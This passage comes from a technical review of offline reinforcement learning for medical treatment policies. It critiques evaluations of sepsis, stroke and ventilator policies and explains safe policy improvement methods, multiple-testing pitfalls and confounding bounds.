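Rhee's study applied the methods to a different disease, ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. It used registry records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals, far more patients than in most sepsis studies. The policy chose among six strategies for preventing further clots, such as one or two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant, with or without a statin. The main outcome was disability after three months, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

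Importance sampling was unusable here because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the data, equivalent to about 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation. This method estimated that the learned policy had an advantage of 0.0069 over the physicians (p = 0.048). With a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours, the estimated advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). An analyst could have reported an improvement based on these results alone.

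Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. A model using only information from before treatment predicted 70% of the variation in disability at three months. Rhee subtracted each patient's predicted outcome from the actual one, did the same for early worsening, and repeated the analysis. The advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). When the outcome was disability after one year, the adjustment turned a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004. A separate analysis without reinforcement learning found that treatment choice did not significantly affect the rate of further strokes.

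Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding", but that may not be quite the right diagnosis. A prediction made on arrival is the same whichever policy the patient then follows, so subtracting it from the disability score should raise the value of both policies equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The original gain does not persist after the subtraction, probably because the fitted models were turning variation in severity into an apparent effect of treatment. That is an estimation error, not necessarily a fault in the reward.

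The p-values are also suspect because they come from 15 rounds of training and testing on overlapping sets of the same patients, so they partly measure how much the computation varies from run to run. Rhee also calculated an E-value, which is meant to express how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result away. The larger gain had an E-value of 18.37, which seems reassuring, but most of that gain disappeared when Rhee changed the reward. Rhee calculated the E-value using a non-standard conversion that makes it grow as the estimate becomes more precise, even if confounding is just as bad.

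All these gains were small in any case. The smallest difference Rhee counts as clinically important is one point on the disability scale. That corresponds to 0.167, so even the gain of 0.0101 was only 6% of it. There was little room to improve because most patients already received the treatment that guidelines recommend. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee puts this at no more than 27%, too little to change the conclusion. Treatment choice still seemed to matter 4.6 times as much in severe strokes as in mild ones. Rhee offers this as a reason to run a trial in patients with severe strokes, not as a reason to follow the policy in them.

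### VentPilot

Researchers have applied the same approach to mechanical ventilation, where clinicians repeatedly adjust the pressure, oxygen and volume of each breath. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* reports an estimated return of 83.3 for VentAI, an early example of such a policy, and 51.1 for physicians. In a second database, VentAI's estimated return was 84.1. These similar results don't rule out a biased evaluation method, because a method with the same bias in both databases would also produce similar results.

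VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published on October 1, 2026, is a current example. It recommends ventilator settings learned from patient records and the preferences of intensive-care specialists. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) gives the main results. The developers built the system with data from 3,002 patients, then tested it first on 283 patients from Seoul National University Hospital and then on 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. They counted ventilator-free days, a standard measure of how long patients are alive and breathing without the machine. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more such days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

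These results compare patients who matched the policy more closely with patients who matched it less closely, as in the example of the stable and unstable patients. The developers weighted the comparisons to allow for measured differences, which makes them better than raw ones. But a patient whose lungs are recovering is easy to manage, and such patients tend to get the standard settings that an algorithm trained on clinicians' choices will also recommend. If the records don't fully capture how easy a patient was to manage, some or all of the 5.0 days could reflect that difference between patients rather than the policy. The Mayo result shows that the association is not limited to one hospital, but it cannot rule out this explanation, because patients there also differ in how easy they are to manage.

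VentPilot's developers also used fitted Q-evaluation, and the policy scored higher than the clinicians. That score is in units of their reward, so it can't be converted into days or used to confirm the 5.0 days. The figures are a good reason to test VentPilot in patients, and Lee and colleagues call for further clinical evaluation. But a hospital can't use them to work out how many days on the ventilator its patients would be spared, or which patients would benefit. Few learned policies have been tested in patients. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 used only historical data, 2 used a simulator and 3 had tried their policy in a prospective trial with patients.

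## What it means to beat the standard of care in one patient state

The estimates in the previous section were averages over all patients, and a good average can hide harm to some of them. Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, looked for such harm among septic patients in MIMIC-III. They evaluated a policy that stayed close to what clinicians usually do. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated its value at 65.3, 2.4 higher than that of the clinicians' policy. (Since 18.4% of the patients died, the scale probably runs from −100 for death to +100 for survival, which would make 2.4 about 1.2 percentage points of survival.) But when they divided the patients into five groups by their condition at the start, two groups seemed likely to do worse under the policy.

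The evidence for both this harm and the gain is weak. The effective sample size was 147, and Keramati and colleagues warn that noise affects their method both when it forms the groups and when it estimates the effect in each. They also tested the method in a sepsis simulator, where the true effects are known. The new policy was better there on average but worse for diabetics, and the method correctly picked out the diabetics.

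### Four different claims

"Better on average" is the weakest of four claims a developer might make. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) defines a safe policy as one whose value is at least as high as that of the policy already in use. This value is an average over everyone who starts treatment, so the policy in the opening three-group example would count as safe even though it lowers survival by 12 points in a tenth of patients.

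A developer may instead claim that the policy is better in a named state. This means that patients in that state do better on average with the learned treatment, not that every patient does. Suppose 70% of the patients in a state survive under standard care and 80% under the learned treatment, and that both figures are exact. The learned treatment may save 10 patients in every 100 and harm nobody, or it may save 30 and kill 20. Nobody ever observes the same patient under both treatments, so the two cases would look the same even in unlimited data.

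In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) works out the narrowest limits that the data allow on the share of patients harmed. The share is at least the fall in survival, or zero if survival doesn't fall. It is at most the smaller of the share who survive under standard care and the share who die under the learned treatment. In this example, the limits are 0 and 20%. Knowing more about the patients can narrow them. Suppose a fifth of the patients are very ill, with survival of 10% under standard care and 20% under the learned treatment, and the rest have survival of 85% and 95%. The treatment can then harm at most 10% of the very ill and 5% of the others, or 6% overall. The upper limit reaches zero only if nobody in the state survives under standard care or everybody survives under the learned treatment.

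The remaining claim is that patients in every starting state do at least as well on average under the policy as they would under standard care. To test this directly for a policy that applies to everyone, researchers would need good evidence in every state, including those that few patients reach. For a restricted policy, they would need it only in the states where the policy changes care.

### When restriction is safe

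Let C be the set of certified states and d(s) the learned policy's treatment in state s. The restricted policy gives d(s) if s is in C and otherwise leaves the patient to standard care, meaning whatever clinicians do when the policy makes no recommendation. An analyst working from records has to assume that clinicians would then treat patients as they did in the records.

It seems obvious that such a policy can do no harm if the learned treatment is better in every certified state, but that depends on what happens after the treatment. Let V_b(s) be the expected outcome for a patient in state s who gets standard care from then on. Let Q_b(s, a) be the expected outcome for a patient who gets treatment a once, in state s, and standard care at every later decision. Both definitions assume that the state includes everything about the patient's past that affects the outcome. The safety condition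 is

Q_b(s, d(s)) ≥ V_b(s) for every state s in C.

If it holds, the restricted policy is at least as good as standard care from every starting state.

To prove this, follow a patient through T decisions under the restricted policy π. The patient passes through states S₁ to S_T, gets treatments A₁ to A_T and has outcome Y. Write V_b(S_T₊₁) for Y, because no decisions remain at that point. Then

Y − V_b(S₁) = [V_b(S₂) − V_b(S₁)] + [V_b(S₃) − V_b(S₂)] + … + [V_b(S_T₊₁) − V_b(S_T)],

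since everything on the right cancels except the first and last values. Now take the average over patients. Among those in state S_t who get treatment A_t, the average of V_b(S_t₊₁) is Q_b(S_t, A_t), because they have had that treatment once and would get standard care afterwards. This gives the performance difference identity:

V_π(s) − V_b(s) = the sum over t of E_π[Q_b(S_t, A_t) − V_b(S_t)], starting from S₁ = s.

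E_π is the average over the courses that patients take under the restricted policy. In an uncertified state the clinicians choose the treatment, so Q_b averages to V_b and the term is zero. In a certified state the safety condition makes the term zero or positive. The sum therefore can't be negative, which completes the proof.

*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the same cancellation to prove a version of the identity that gives later rewards less weight. The conclusion is a case of the policy improvement theorem, which comes from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook and is presented in *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021).

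The identity depends on how often patients would reach each state under the new policy, which nobody has observed. But the safety condition makes every term at least zero, so these frequencies affect only the size of the gain, not its sign. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the identity to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). Its version swaps the two policies, using state frequencies under the old policy, which are in the records, and values under the new policy, which nobody has tried.

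Q_b is also easier to estimate than the value of a whole policy, because patients' histories don't have to match the policy from start to finish. An analyst can use every patient who got the recommended treatment in state s, whatever the clinicians did later. This may be why algorithms that improve on recorded behaviour only once do well. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* that a single improvement step beat the published results of repeated improvement on much of a standard benchmark. In medicine, though, one four-hour dose may change the outcome very little, and small differences are hard to detect.

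### A correct comparison that certifies the wrong thing

Suppose that 70% of patients in state A survive under standard care. The learned treatment moves them to state B, where 90% survive if clinicians keep following the learned policy and 40% survive if they go back to standard care. This would happen with a drug that works only when followed by a second, rarely used drug.

A developer compares the full policy with standard care, finds that 90% of patients in state A survive under the policy and 70% under standard care, and certifies A. The developer does not certify state B because too few patients in the records reached it. The restricted policy now gives the learned treatment in A, which moves the patients to B, and then returns them to standard care, under which 40% survive. That is 30 more deaths per 100 patients than if the hospital had never used the policy. The developer's 90% figure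 was correct, but only for the full policy, which keeps patients on the learned treatment in B.

| States where the hospital uses the learned policy | Survival from A | Survival from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The safety condition prevents this mistake. In A, the learned treatment followed by standard care yields 0.4, less than the 0.7 from standard care alone, so A fails. In B, it yields 0.9, compared with 0.4 from standard care alone, so B passes, and using the policy only in B harms nobody. The mistake is easy to make because Q-learning and most offline reinforcement learning methods estimate a treatment's value assuming the learned policy is used afterward, which gives 0.9 for state A.

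The condition is cautious enough to exclude A even though patients there would do best under the full policy, whose gain of 0.2 is a loss of 0.3 in A plus a gain of 0.5 in B. One way to recover the gain is to certify B first, then treat standard care with the learned policy in B as the new baseline. Against that baseline, the learned treatment in A yields 0.9 and the usual one 0.7, so A now passes. But A's certificate then depends on B's, so if later data cast doubt on B, the hospital has to stop using the policy in both states. Petrik and colleagues say this kind of interaction is why combining two policies state by state is not straightforward.

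### Assigning patients or assigning decisions

Comparing 0.9 with 0.7 would be right if the hospital assigned patients in A to the learned policy for their whole stay. Keramati and colleagues define the effect in each group as the difference between following the new policy throughout and following the old one throughout, given the patient's initial state. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) does the same in education, sorting arriving students into subgroups by their initial state and giving each subgroup the teaching policy that is likely to gain most over the instructors' usual one. A trial that randomises patients between a learned policy and ordinary care also measures this kind of effect, so a good result does not show that a version that switches back and forth between them is also better than ordinary care.

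Assigning whole patients avoids the problem in the two-state example, but the hospital has to keep following the policy, even in states that few patients have ever been in. The analyst also has to estimate the value of a complete course of treatment from the few patient histories that match it. Clinicians can also override recommendations, and they may believe that doing so is safer. If they went back to standard care for a random 40% of the patients who reached B, survival from A would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the policy would have no advantage left. With more overrides than that, patients in A would do worse than if they had never started the policy.

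### Testing a hundred states

An analyst has to estimate these values and test each state, and some states will pass by chance. Suppose the learned policy makes no difference in any of 100 states, and the analyst certifies every state where a one-sided test at the 5% level shows a benefit. About five states will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. With the AI Clinician's 750 states, about 37 would pass under the same assumption of no difference.

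The problem remains when some of the benefits are real. If the policy helps in 10 of the 100 states, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the benefit, the analyst will on average certify about 5 states correctly and 4.5 wrongly. Wrongly certifying a state causes no extra deaths if the two treatments are equally good, but a state where the learned treatment is slightly worse is almost as likely to pass the test.

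The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. Testing each of 100 states at the 0.05% level keeps the chance of even one false certificate below 5%. But the analyst then needs about 2.8 times as many patients in each state to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given benefit.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, applied the Bonferroni correction to 21,189 intensive-care stays, with 200 states and 30 possible treatments. They concluded with 99% confidence that 69.9% of the clinicians' choices were worse than the policy's. This is hard to believe, and the test they used is a likely reason. They estimated the value of each treatment 100 times, from random resamples of the patients, and then tested whether the 100 values for one treatment tended to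 rank below the 100 values for another. With 1,000 resamples, the test would detect smaller differences even though the number of patients would be the same. The test therefore understates the uncertainty, and the Bonferroni correction can't make up for that. A better test would measure how often the difference between two treatments changed sign from one resample to the next.

The estimated gains in states that pass a test also tend to be too high. Suppose the learned treatment raises survival by 2 points in each of 100 states, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. A state passes at the 5% level only if its estimate is above 4.9 points. About 16 states will pass, and their average estimated gain will be 6.5 points, more than three times the true gain. The certificates are all correct, because the treatment does raise survival in those states, but a hospital that expected 6.5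 points would gain only 2. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns for similar reasons that ranking subgroups by estimated benefit alone can lead to unstable decisions.

The usual solution is to choose the states with one set of patients and estimate the gains with another, which corrects for luck but not for confounding. Keramati and colleagues do this, which leaves fewer patients for each step. They also penalise groups whose effects are uncertain. In simulated stays of 13 decisions, a version of their method without these safeguards against noise split the patients into 26 groups on average, while the full method found 4.

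### Where two treatments are nearly equal

When two treatments are nearly equal in a patient state, choosing the slightly worse one does the patient little harm, but such states make it harder for the analyst to estimate how good the whole policy is.

Suppose again that the two treatments are equal in all 100 states, that each state has the same number of patients, and that each estimated difference has a standard error of 3 points. The learned policy uses the new treatment wherever its estimate is higher, which is in about 50 states. The estimated gain in those states averages 2.4 points, or 1.2 points over all patients. If the analyst treats the policy as if it had been chosen in advance, the standard error of this average is about 0.2 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 1.6, even though the true gain is zero. With four times as many patients, the estimate and its standard error would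 both halve, so the interval would still exclude zero.

If the new treatment were better by 20 points everywhere, the same formula would work well, because chance would almost never change which treatment looked better. The right interval therefore depends on how close the true differences are to zero, which the analyst is trying to find out. Statisticians call this problem non-regularity. Wang and Tom note that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work well here.

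This bias matters more if near-ties between treatments are common. Laber, Lizotte and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic treatment regimes*, expect them to be, because treatment effects in most clinical trials are small compared with the noise. *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment* (2016) adds that some groups of patients often get no benefit from the treatment. Pulling small estimated differences towards zero reduces the bias at exact ties, but Laber and colleagues show that doing so too aggressively can make the estimates arbitrarily bad when the true difference is small but not zero.

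In *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, Wei (2025) proposes a method that estimates the policy and its value in sequence. The method gives up some precision so that its intervals remain valid when several policies are equally good. Wei applies it to a trial of Drink Less, an app for people who want to drink less alcohol. The trial randomised users every day to no notification, a standard one or a new one.

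The safety condition avoids part of the difficulty because Q_b assumes standard care after the first treatment, so its definition doesn't involve picking the best of several estimates. If the analyst fixes the state and treatment in advance, an ordinary confidence interval for Q_b(s, d(s)) − V_b(s) is valid in large samples. The problem returns if the analyst uses the same data to choose the treatment.

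A restricted policy also leaves care as it is when there is a near-tie. *Resampling-based Confidence Intervals for Model-free Robust Inference on Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2019) similarly suggests that when several rules are equally good, one can choose the rule that treats the fewest people, which saves money and avoids needless risk. Leaving care unchanged loses little in any one state, but a policy whose benefits are all small may never be certified. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 80% to 90% in one state, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 155 patients on each treatment. For a rise from 80% to 81%, it needs about 19,400. The data of Liu and colleagues contain 335,703 four-hour steps, an average of 56 for each combination of state and treatment.

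### Patients who share a state but not a prognosis

Making the states broader would put more patients in each one, but it would also group together patients who differ in important ways. Liu and colleagues found that when healthier and sicker patients share a state, the confounding described earlier biases a sepsis policy towards too little treatment.

Liu and colleagues compared doses within each patient state to check whether the state left out information that clinicians used. Ordinary clustering often put patients with and without septic shock in the same state, yet clinicians gave them very different doses of vasopressor, so they were evidently using information missing from the state. Liu and colleagues then gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatments and outcomes, and clustered the patients again. The doses within each state became more alike, although some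 mixing remained. Any analyst with the same records could run this check before certifying a state. Even with the improved states, however, a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid scored about as well as the clinicians did, so some bias from missing information probably remained.

Certifying a mixed state can cause harm even when the estimated gain is exactly right. Suppose the learned treatment raises survival by 12 points in half of the patients in a state and lowers it by 6 points in the other half. The average gain is 3 points, so certifying the state is correct. At another hospital, only a quarter of the patients in that state benefit, and the treatment lowers average survival by 1.5 points. The same shift can happen within one hospital, because using the policy in one state changes which patients arrive in the next. The safety condition does not cover this case, since its proof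 assumes that V_b and Q_b are the same however a patient reached the state.

Finer patient groups would help if clinicians could recognise them in time. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, re-examines sepsis policies in separate patient groups and recommends this as a way to find who might benefit. Those groups are based partly on how each patient's stay ended, which nobody knows when choosing a dose. They can suggest where to look for a benefit, but a clinician must be able to identify a certified state before treatment. Each further division also leaves fewer patients per state and requires more tests. If Liu and colleagues had split each state in two, they would have had 400 states to test and an average of 28 four-hour steps for each treatment in each state.

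## Methods that change care only where the data support it

Few sets of hospital records are large enough to certify a learned policy separately for each patient state. Several methods instead apply caution while learning the policy, starting from existing care (the baseline) and departing from it only where the evidence is strong enough. They differ in what evidence they require and which mistakes their guarantees protect against.

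### Accepting or rejecting a whole policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tests a policy as a whole. The user chooses a minimum value, such as the clinicians' survival rate, and an acceptable error rate δ. The algorithm searches a fifth of the recorded histories for one candidate policy, then uses importance sampling on the other four fifths to calculate a lower confidence limit for the candidate's value. If the limit reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the policy; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Testing only one candidate avoids the problem of multiple tests.

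The limit's reliability depends on how the analyst calculates it. The strictest version uses a concentration inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. In 100,000 simulated trials with an allowed error rate of 5%, it made no errors, so it must reject many good policies. A bootstrap version, which resamples the data to see how much the average varies, had an error rate close to 5%, but it can exceed the allowed rate for some distributions. Both versions assume that future patients will respond as past ones did.

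Retraining adds further risk. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the probability of error over k rounds of improvement from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the error rate allowed in each round. A hospital that retrained its policy every month at a 5% error rate could therefore have up to a 60% chance of adopting at least one substandard policy within a year.

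Importance sampling is the main obstacle for sepsis, because so few histories match a policy from start to finish. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the data such methods need grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The methods also accept or reject a whole policy based on its average performance, so with enough data the policy in the opening three-group example would pass. The search can blend the new policy with the old one, but only in the same proportions in every state.

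### The worst case for a difference

Petrik and colleagues wanted a method that could follow the learned policy in some states and the baseline in others. They estimate a model of how patients move between states, with a margin of error for each combination of state and treatment. Many models fit within those margins. For each policy π they find the model ξ under which its advantage over the baseline,

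V_π(ξ) − V_b(ξ),

is smallest, and they choose the policy for which this smallest advantage is largest. The baseline's advantage over itself is always zero, so the chosen policy can't be worse than the baseline as long as the true model lies within the margins.

The formula values both policies under the same model, so the method is less cautious than the usual test, which compares the new policy at its worst with the baseline at its best. In one of the paper's examples, the new policy gains 1 point over the baseline at the first decision, where the model is exact. At the second decision, both policies choose the same treatment, which may be worth −10 or +10. The new policy's total is therefore −9 or 11, and the baseline's is −10 or 10. The usual test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the improvement, although the new policy is better by 1 in either case.

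The best policy by this criterion may involve tossing a coin. Suppose treatment 1 beats usual care by 1 point if one model is right and by nothing if another is, while treatment 2 does the reverse. Neither treatment guarantees a gain, but giving each to half of the patients gains half a point under both models. (It would also amount to a randomised trial, which would eventually show which model was right.)

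Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so it is impractical for most realistic problems. Petrik and colleagues offer a shortcut that assumes the model makes no errors about the treatments the baseline uses. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline uses every treatment at least some of the time, the shortcut ignores all the uncertainty. Without the shortcut, the margins can be too wide to be useful. For the sepsis data of Liu and colleagues, which average 56 records per combination, the formula used by Petrik and colleagues gives a margin of 2.3 at 95% confidence. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on that scale, so this margin would not exclude any distribution.

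### Copying the clinicians where records are few

The method of Laroche and colleagues, called SPIBB, replaces the worst-case search with a count. The analyst sets a threshold N. If the records contain fewer than N cases of treatment a in state s, the new policy gives that treatment exactly as often as the clinicians did:

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s).

SPIBB assigns the rest of the probability to the better-recorded treatment with the highest estimated value. Suppose clinicians give 70% of patients in a given state a standard dose, 25% a low dose and 5% a high dose, and only the high dose has too few records to meet the threshold. SPIBB still assigns the high dose to 5% of patients, and it assigns the other 95% whichever of the two remaining doses has the higher estimated value.

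SPIBB also avoids the problem in the previous section, where a drug helped only if a second, rarely used drug followed. It calculates the first drug's value using clinicians' usual choices for later treatment wherever the records contain little data, so it would leave care unchanged.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy loses at most ζ against the baseline. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, restate the formula as

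ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)] − the gain predicted by the model.

Here V_max is the largest possible outcome, |X| is the number of states and |A| is the number of treatments. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later outcomes, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the planning horizon, counted in decisions.

This guarantee is very weak at the thresholds people use. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which introduces a more flexible version of the method, uses a threshold of 10 in its experiments. For the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, with survival scored as 1 and death as 0, ten decisions and 95% confidence, the first term of ζ is about 413 at that threshold, although no policy could lose more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would require a threshold of about 680 million records for each treatment in each state.

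The case for SPIBB rests on simulations. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each of several small artificial problems, such as moving around a grid of 25 squares. SPIBB did better than the competing methods both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. They also tried a variant that can reduce the use of a rarely recorded treatment if its results look bad. This variant has no safety guarantee, but it was even safer in their experiments. It could be less safe in medicine, where a rare treatment may have bad results because clinicians save it for the sickest patients.

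Hospitals also don't know their clinicians' policy exactly. Simão and colleagues estimate it from the frequencies in the records, and in their simulations this reduced performance only slightly. But copying those frequencies is equivalent to leaving the decision to clinicians only if the recorded state includes everything relevant that they saw. If clinicians give a high dose to the 5% of patients in a state who look worst at the bedside, software that gives it to a random 5% will treat many of the wrong people. A hospital can avoid the problem by having the software make no recommendation in that state.

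### Where a count and a worst-case bound disagree

Suppose each patient needs one decision, between a usual treatment and an alternative, and the records cover four states. SPIBB uses a threshold of 10. A worst-case method adopts the alternative only if its lowest plausible survival rate is above the highest plausible rate for the usual treatment. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rate observed in n patients is wrong by more than √[ln(1/α) / 2n] in a given direction with probability at most α. Dividing a 5% error probability equally among the eight rates in the table gives each a margin of 1.59/√n.

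| State | Survived on usual treatment | Survived on alternative | SPIBB | Lowest rate for alternative, highest for usual | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 83 of 100 (83%) | Switch | 67%, 85% | Keep |
| 2 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | Switch | 69%, 67% | Switch |
| 3 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | Keep | 44%, 28% | Switch |
| 4 | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | Keep | 0%, 79% | Keep |

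The methods differ in states 1 and 3. In state 1, SPIBB switches everyone to the alternative because 100 records are enough by its standard and the observed survival rate is 83%, compared with 80% under standard care. If the alternative's true survival rate were 77%, a result this good would still occur about 9% of the time, and switching would lead to 3 more deaths per 100 patients. The worst-case method avoids this risk, but if the 3-point gain is real, it would need about 11,300 patients on each treatment to detect it.

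In state 3, SPIBB ignores an 80-point difference because it rests on only eight patients, while the worst-case method finds that chance is an unlikely explanation. Ignoring the difference may be the better choice, but for another reason. The eight patients, who all got an unusual treatment and survived, may have been about to recover anyway. The worst-case method's margin allows only for chance, and neither method accounts for why those patients were treated differently.

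### When everyone followed the same rule

Sometimes the records contain no comparison between treatments for similar patients. If a hospital gives a drug to every patient with a score of 40 or more and to nobody else, no untreated patient has a score of 50 and no treated patient has a score of 30. Importance sampling fails because the chance of the other treatment is zero. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) instead use partial identification, which finds the range of answers consistent with the data rather than a single answer. The records already show the outcome wherever a new rule agrees with the old one. Where the rules differ, they bound the outcome by assuming a limit on how quickly effects can change from one kind of patient to another. They then choose the rule whose worst-case outcome is best.

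Suppose doctors give a drug to patients who score 40 or more. Patients just above and just below that cutoff are otherwise alike, and comparing them shows that the drug raises survival by 10 percentage points. If this effect can change by at most 2 percentage points for each point of the score, the drug can't reduce survival at scores from 35 to 40, so the method would lower the cutoff to 35. If the effect could change by up to 5 percentage points, the method would lower the cutoff only to 38.

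The guarantee applies only to the average outcome among patients whose treatment changes. If the hospital could choose only between cutoffs of 40 and 32, and patients were evenly spread between them, the method would pick 32 because the average gain is at least 2 points. Patients with a score of 32 might still lose 6 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a score that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, see when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. They used 1,891 cases from an experiment that randomised whether the judge saw the score. When they gave little weight to preventing new violent crimes, they could safely improve the score's existing rule by classifying more people as low risk. When they gave it a lot of weight, the method kept the existing rule. For the score's overall recommendation on bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change. So with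 the same data, whether a change counts as safe can depend on how bad the decision-maker considers each outcome.

The assumption is easier to defend when cutoffs differ from place to place. Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2026), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, use a Colombian student loan programme in which each region set its own minimum test score. A student just below the cutoff in one region would have qualified in another, so the records show what loans did for similar students there. The method allows differences between regions to vary with the test score, but only gradually. They found that changing the cutoffs brought small improvements, even when the total number of eligible students stayed fixed. Hospitals with different treatment thresholds could supply the same kind of evidence, provided no hospital moved its threshold outside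 the range already in use.

### Allowing for what the records leave out

Kallus and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), allow for unmeasured confounding. They start from each patient's chance of getting the treatment, given the recorded data, and assume that unrecorded variables could have multiplied or divided the odds by up to Γ. They then look for the policy that most improves on a baseline, usually the standard of care, under the least favourable odds in that range. If the true odds fall within the range, the policy should do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error.

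In the earlier example of 200 patients with identical records, survival was 66% with a useless drug and 84% without it, because clinicians mostly treated those who looked worse. Suppose every patient with this record now gets the drug, and a learned policy would withhold it.

Half of the 200 patients went untreated, so each untreated patient stands for two people on average. With a hidden factor of Γ, each could stand for between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ people, or 1.5 to 3 if Γ is 2. In the worst case for the policy, the 16 untreated patients who died stand for 48 people out of 200, which gives 76% survival without the drug. The 34 treated patients who died stand for 51 people, which gives 74.5% survival with it. Withholding the drug still looks better by 1.5 percentage points.

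If Γ is 4, the same calculation gives 60% survival without the drug and 79% with it, so the hospital would leave care unchanged. In this example 4 is the correct value, because clinicians treated 80% of the patients who looked worse, which is odds of 4 to 1, while the records suggest even odds. The apparent gain disappears once Γ reaches about 2.1. An analyst can calculate this threshold, but the records can't show whether the real Γ is above it, so someone who knows how clinicians made the decision has to judge.

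*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) refines the calculation with a new estimator that has tighter bounds. In the paper's simulations, it was the only method that remained reliable as hidden confounding grew. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) treats a policy's worst-case value and its worst-case gain over a baseline as separate goals, which coincide if there is no hidden confounding. The gain is the relevant goal for a restricted policy, for the same reason as in the example from Petrik and colleagues.

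### Abstaining where good policies disagree

An analyst can also use near-ties between treatments, which make a policy's value hard to estimate, to decide where to leave care alone. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) first find the policy that does best in the data, then all the others that do almost as well. The method can abstain for patients whom these policies would treat differently. For example, if every policy under consideration treats patients whose score is above some cutoff, and cutoffs from 60 to 70 do about equally well, the method would treat patients above 70, not treat those below 60, and abstain for those in between.

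Sawarni and colleagues turn this into a restricted policy by using the baseline wherever the learned policy abstains. They produce several versions that differ in how readily they abstain, and test each on held-out data. They divide the error rate among the versions, as in a Bonferroni correction, and adopt the first version whose lower confidence limit shows a gain over the baseline. If none does, care stays the same.

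In more than 2,000 simulated runs with a permitted error rate of 5%, the method's error rate stayed at or below that level. With 500 patients or fewer, a simpler method that tested the single best policy without abstention did better. With 1,000 or more, the method with abstention led to improvements more often, and to larger ones, than the simpler method or either of two versions of the 2015 test by Thomas and colleagues. The simulations had one decision between two treatments, no unmeasured confounding, and at least a 10% chance of each treatment for every patient. Sepsis records don't reliably meet any of these conditions. The final test also measures average value, so passing it doesn't show that the policy is better in every state where it changes care.

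### What the ICU-Sepsis benchmark can settle

Rare treatments also cause problems for the benchmarks researchers use to compare these methods. ICU-Sepsis has 17,825 combinations of patient state and treatment (713 states and 25 treatments), and clinicians used only 2,238 of them more than 20 times. For the other 15,587, the benchmark uses invented outcomes. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines how much the rankings of methods depend on these invented outcomes.

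By default, ICU-Sepsis uses a mean rule, which assumes that a rarely recorded treatment works as well as the average of the well-recorded treatments in the same state. Its software also offers a terminate rule, under which a patient given a rarely recorded treatment dies. Under the mean rule, a policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.780, close to the clinicians' 0.782. Under the terminate rule, the survival rate falls to 0.008 for random treatment and 0.416 for the clinicians.

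Alif and colleagues prove that the two rules bracket the truth. Let J_term and J_mean be a policy's survival rates under the two rules, and let p be the chance that a patient gets at least one rarely recorded treatment. For any policy, whatever those treatments really do,

J_term ≤ true survival ≤ J_term + p.

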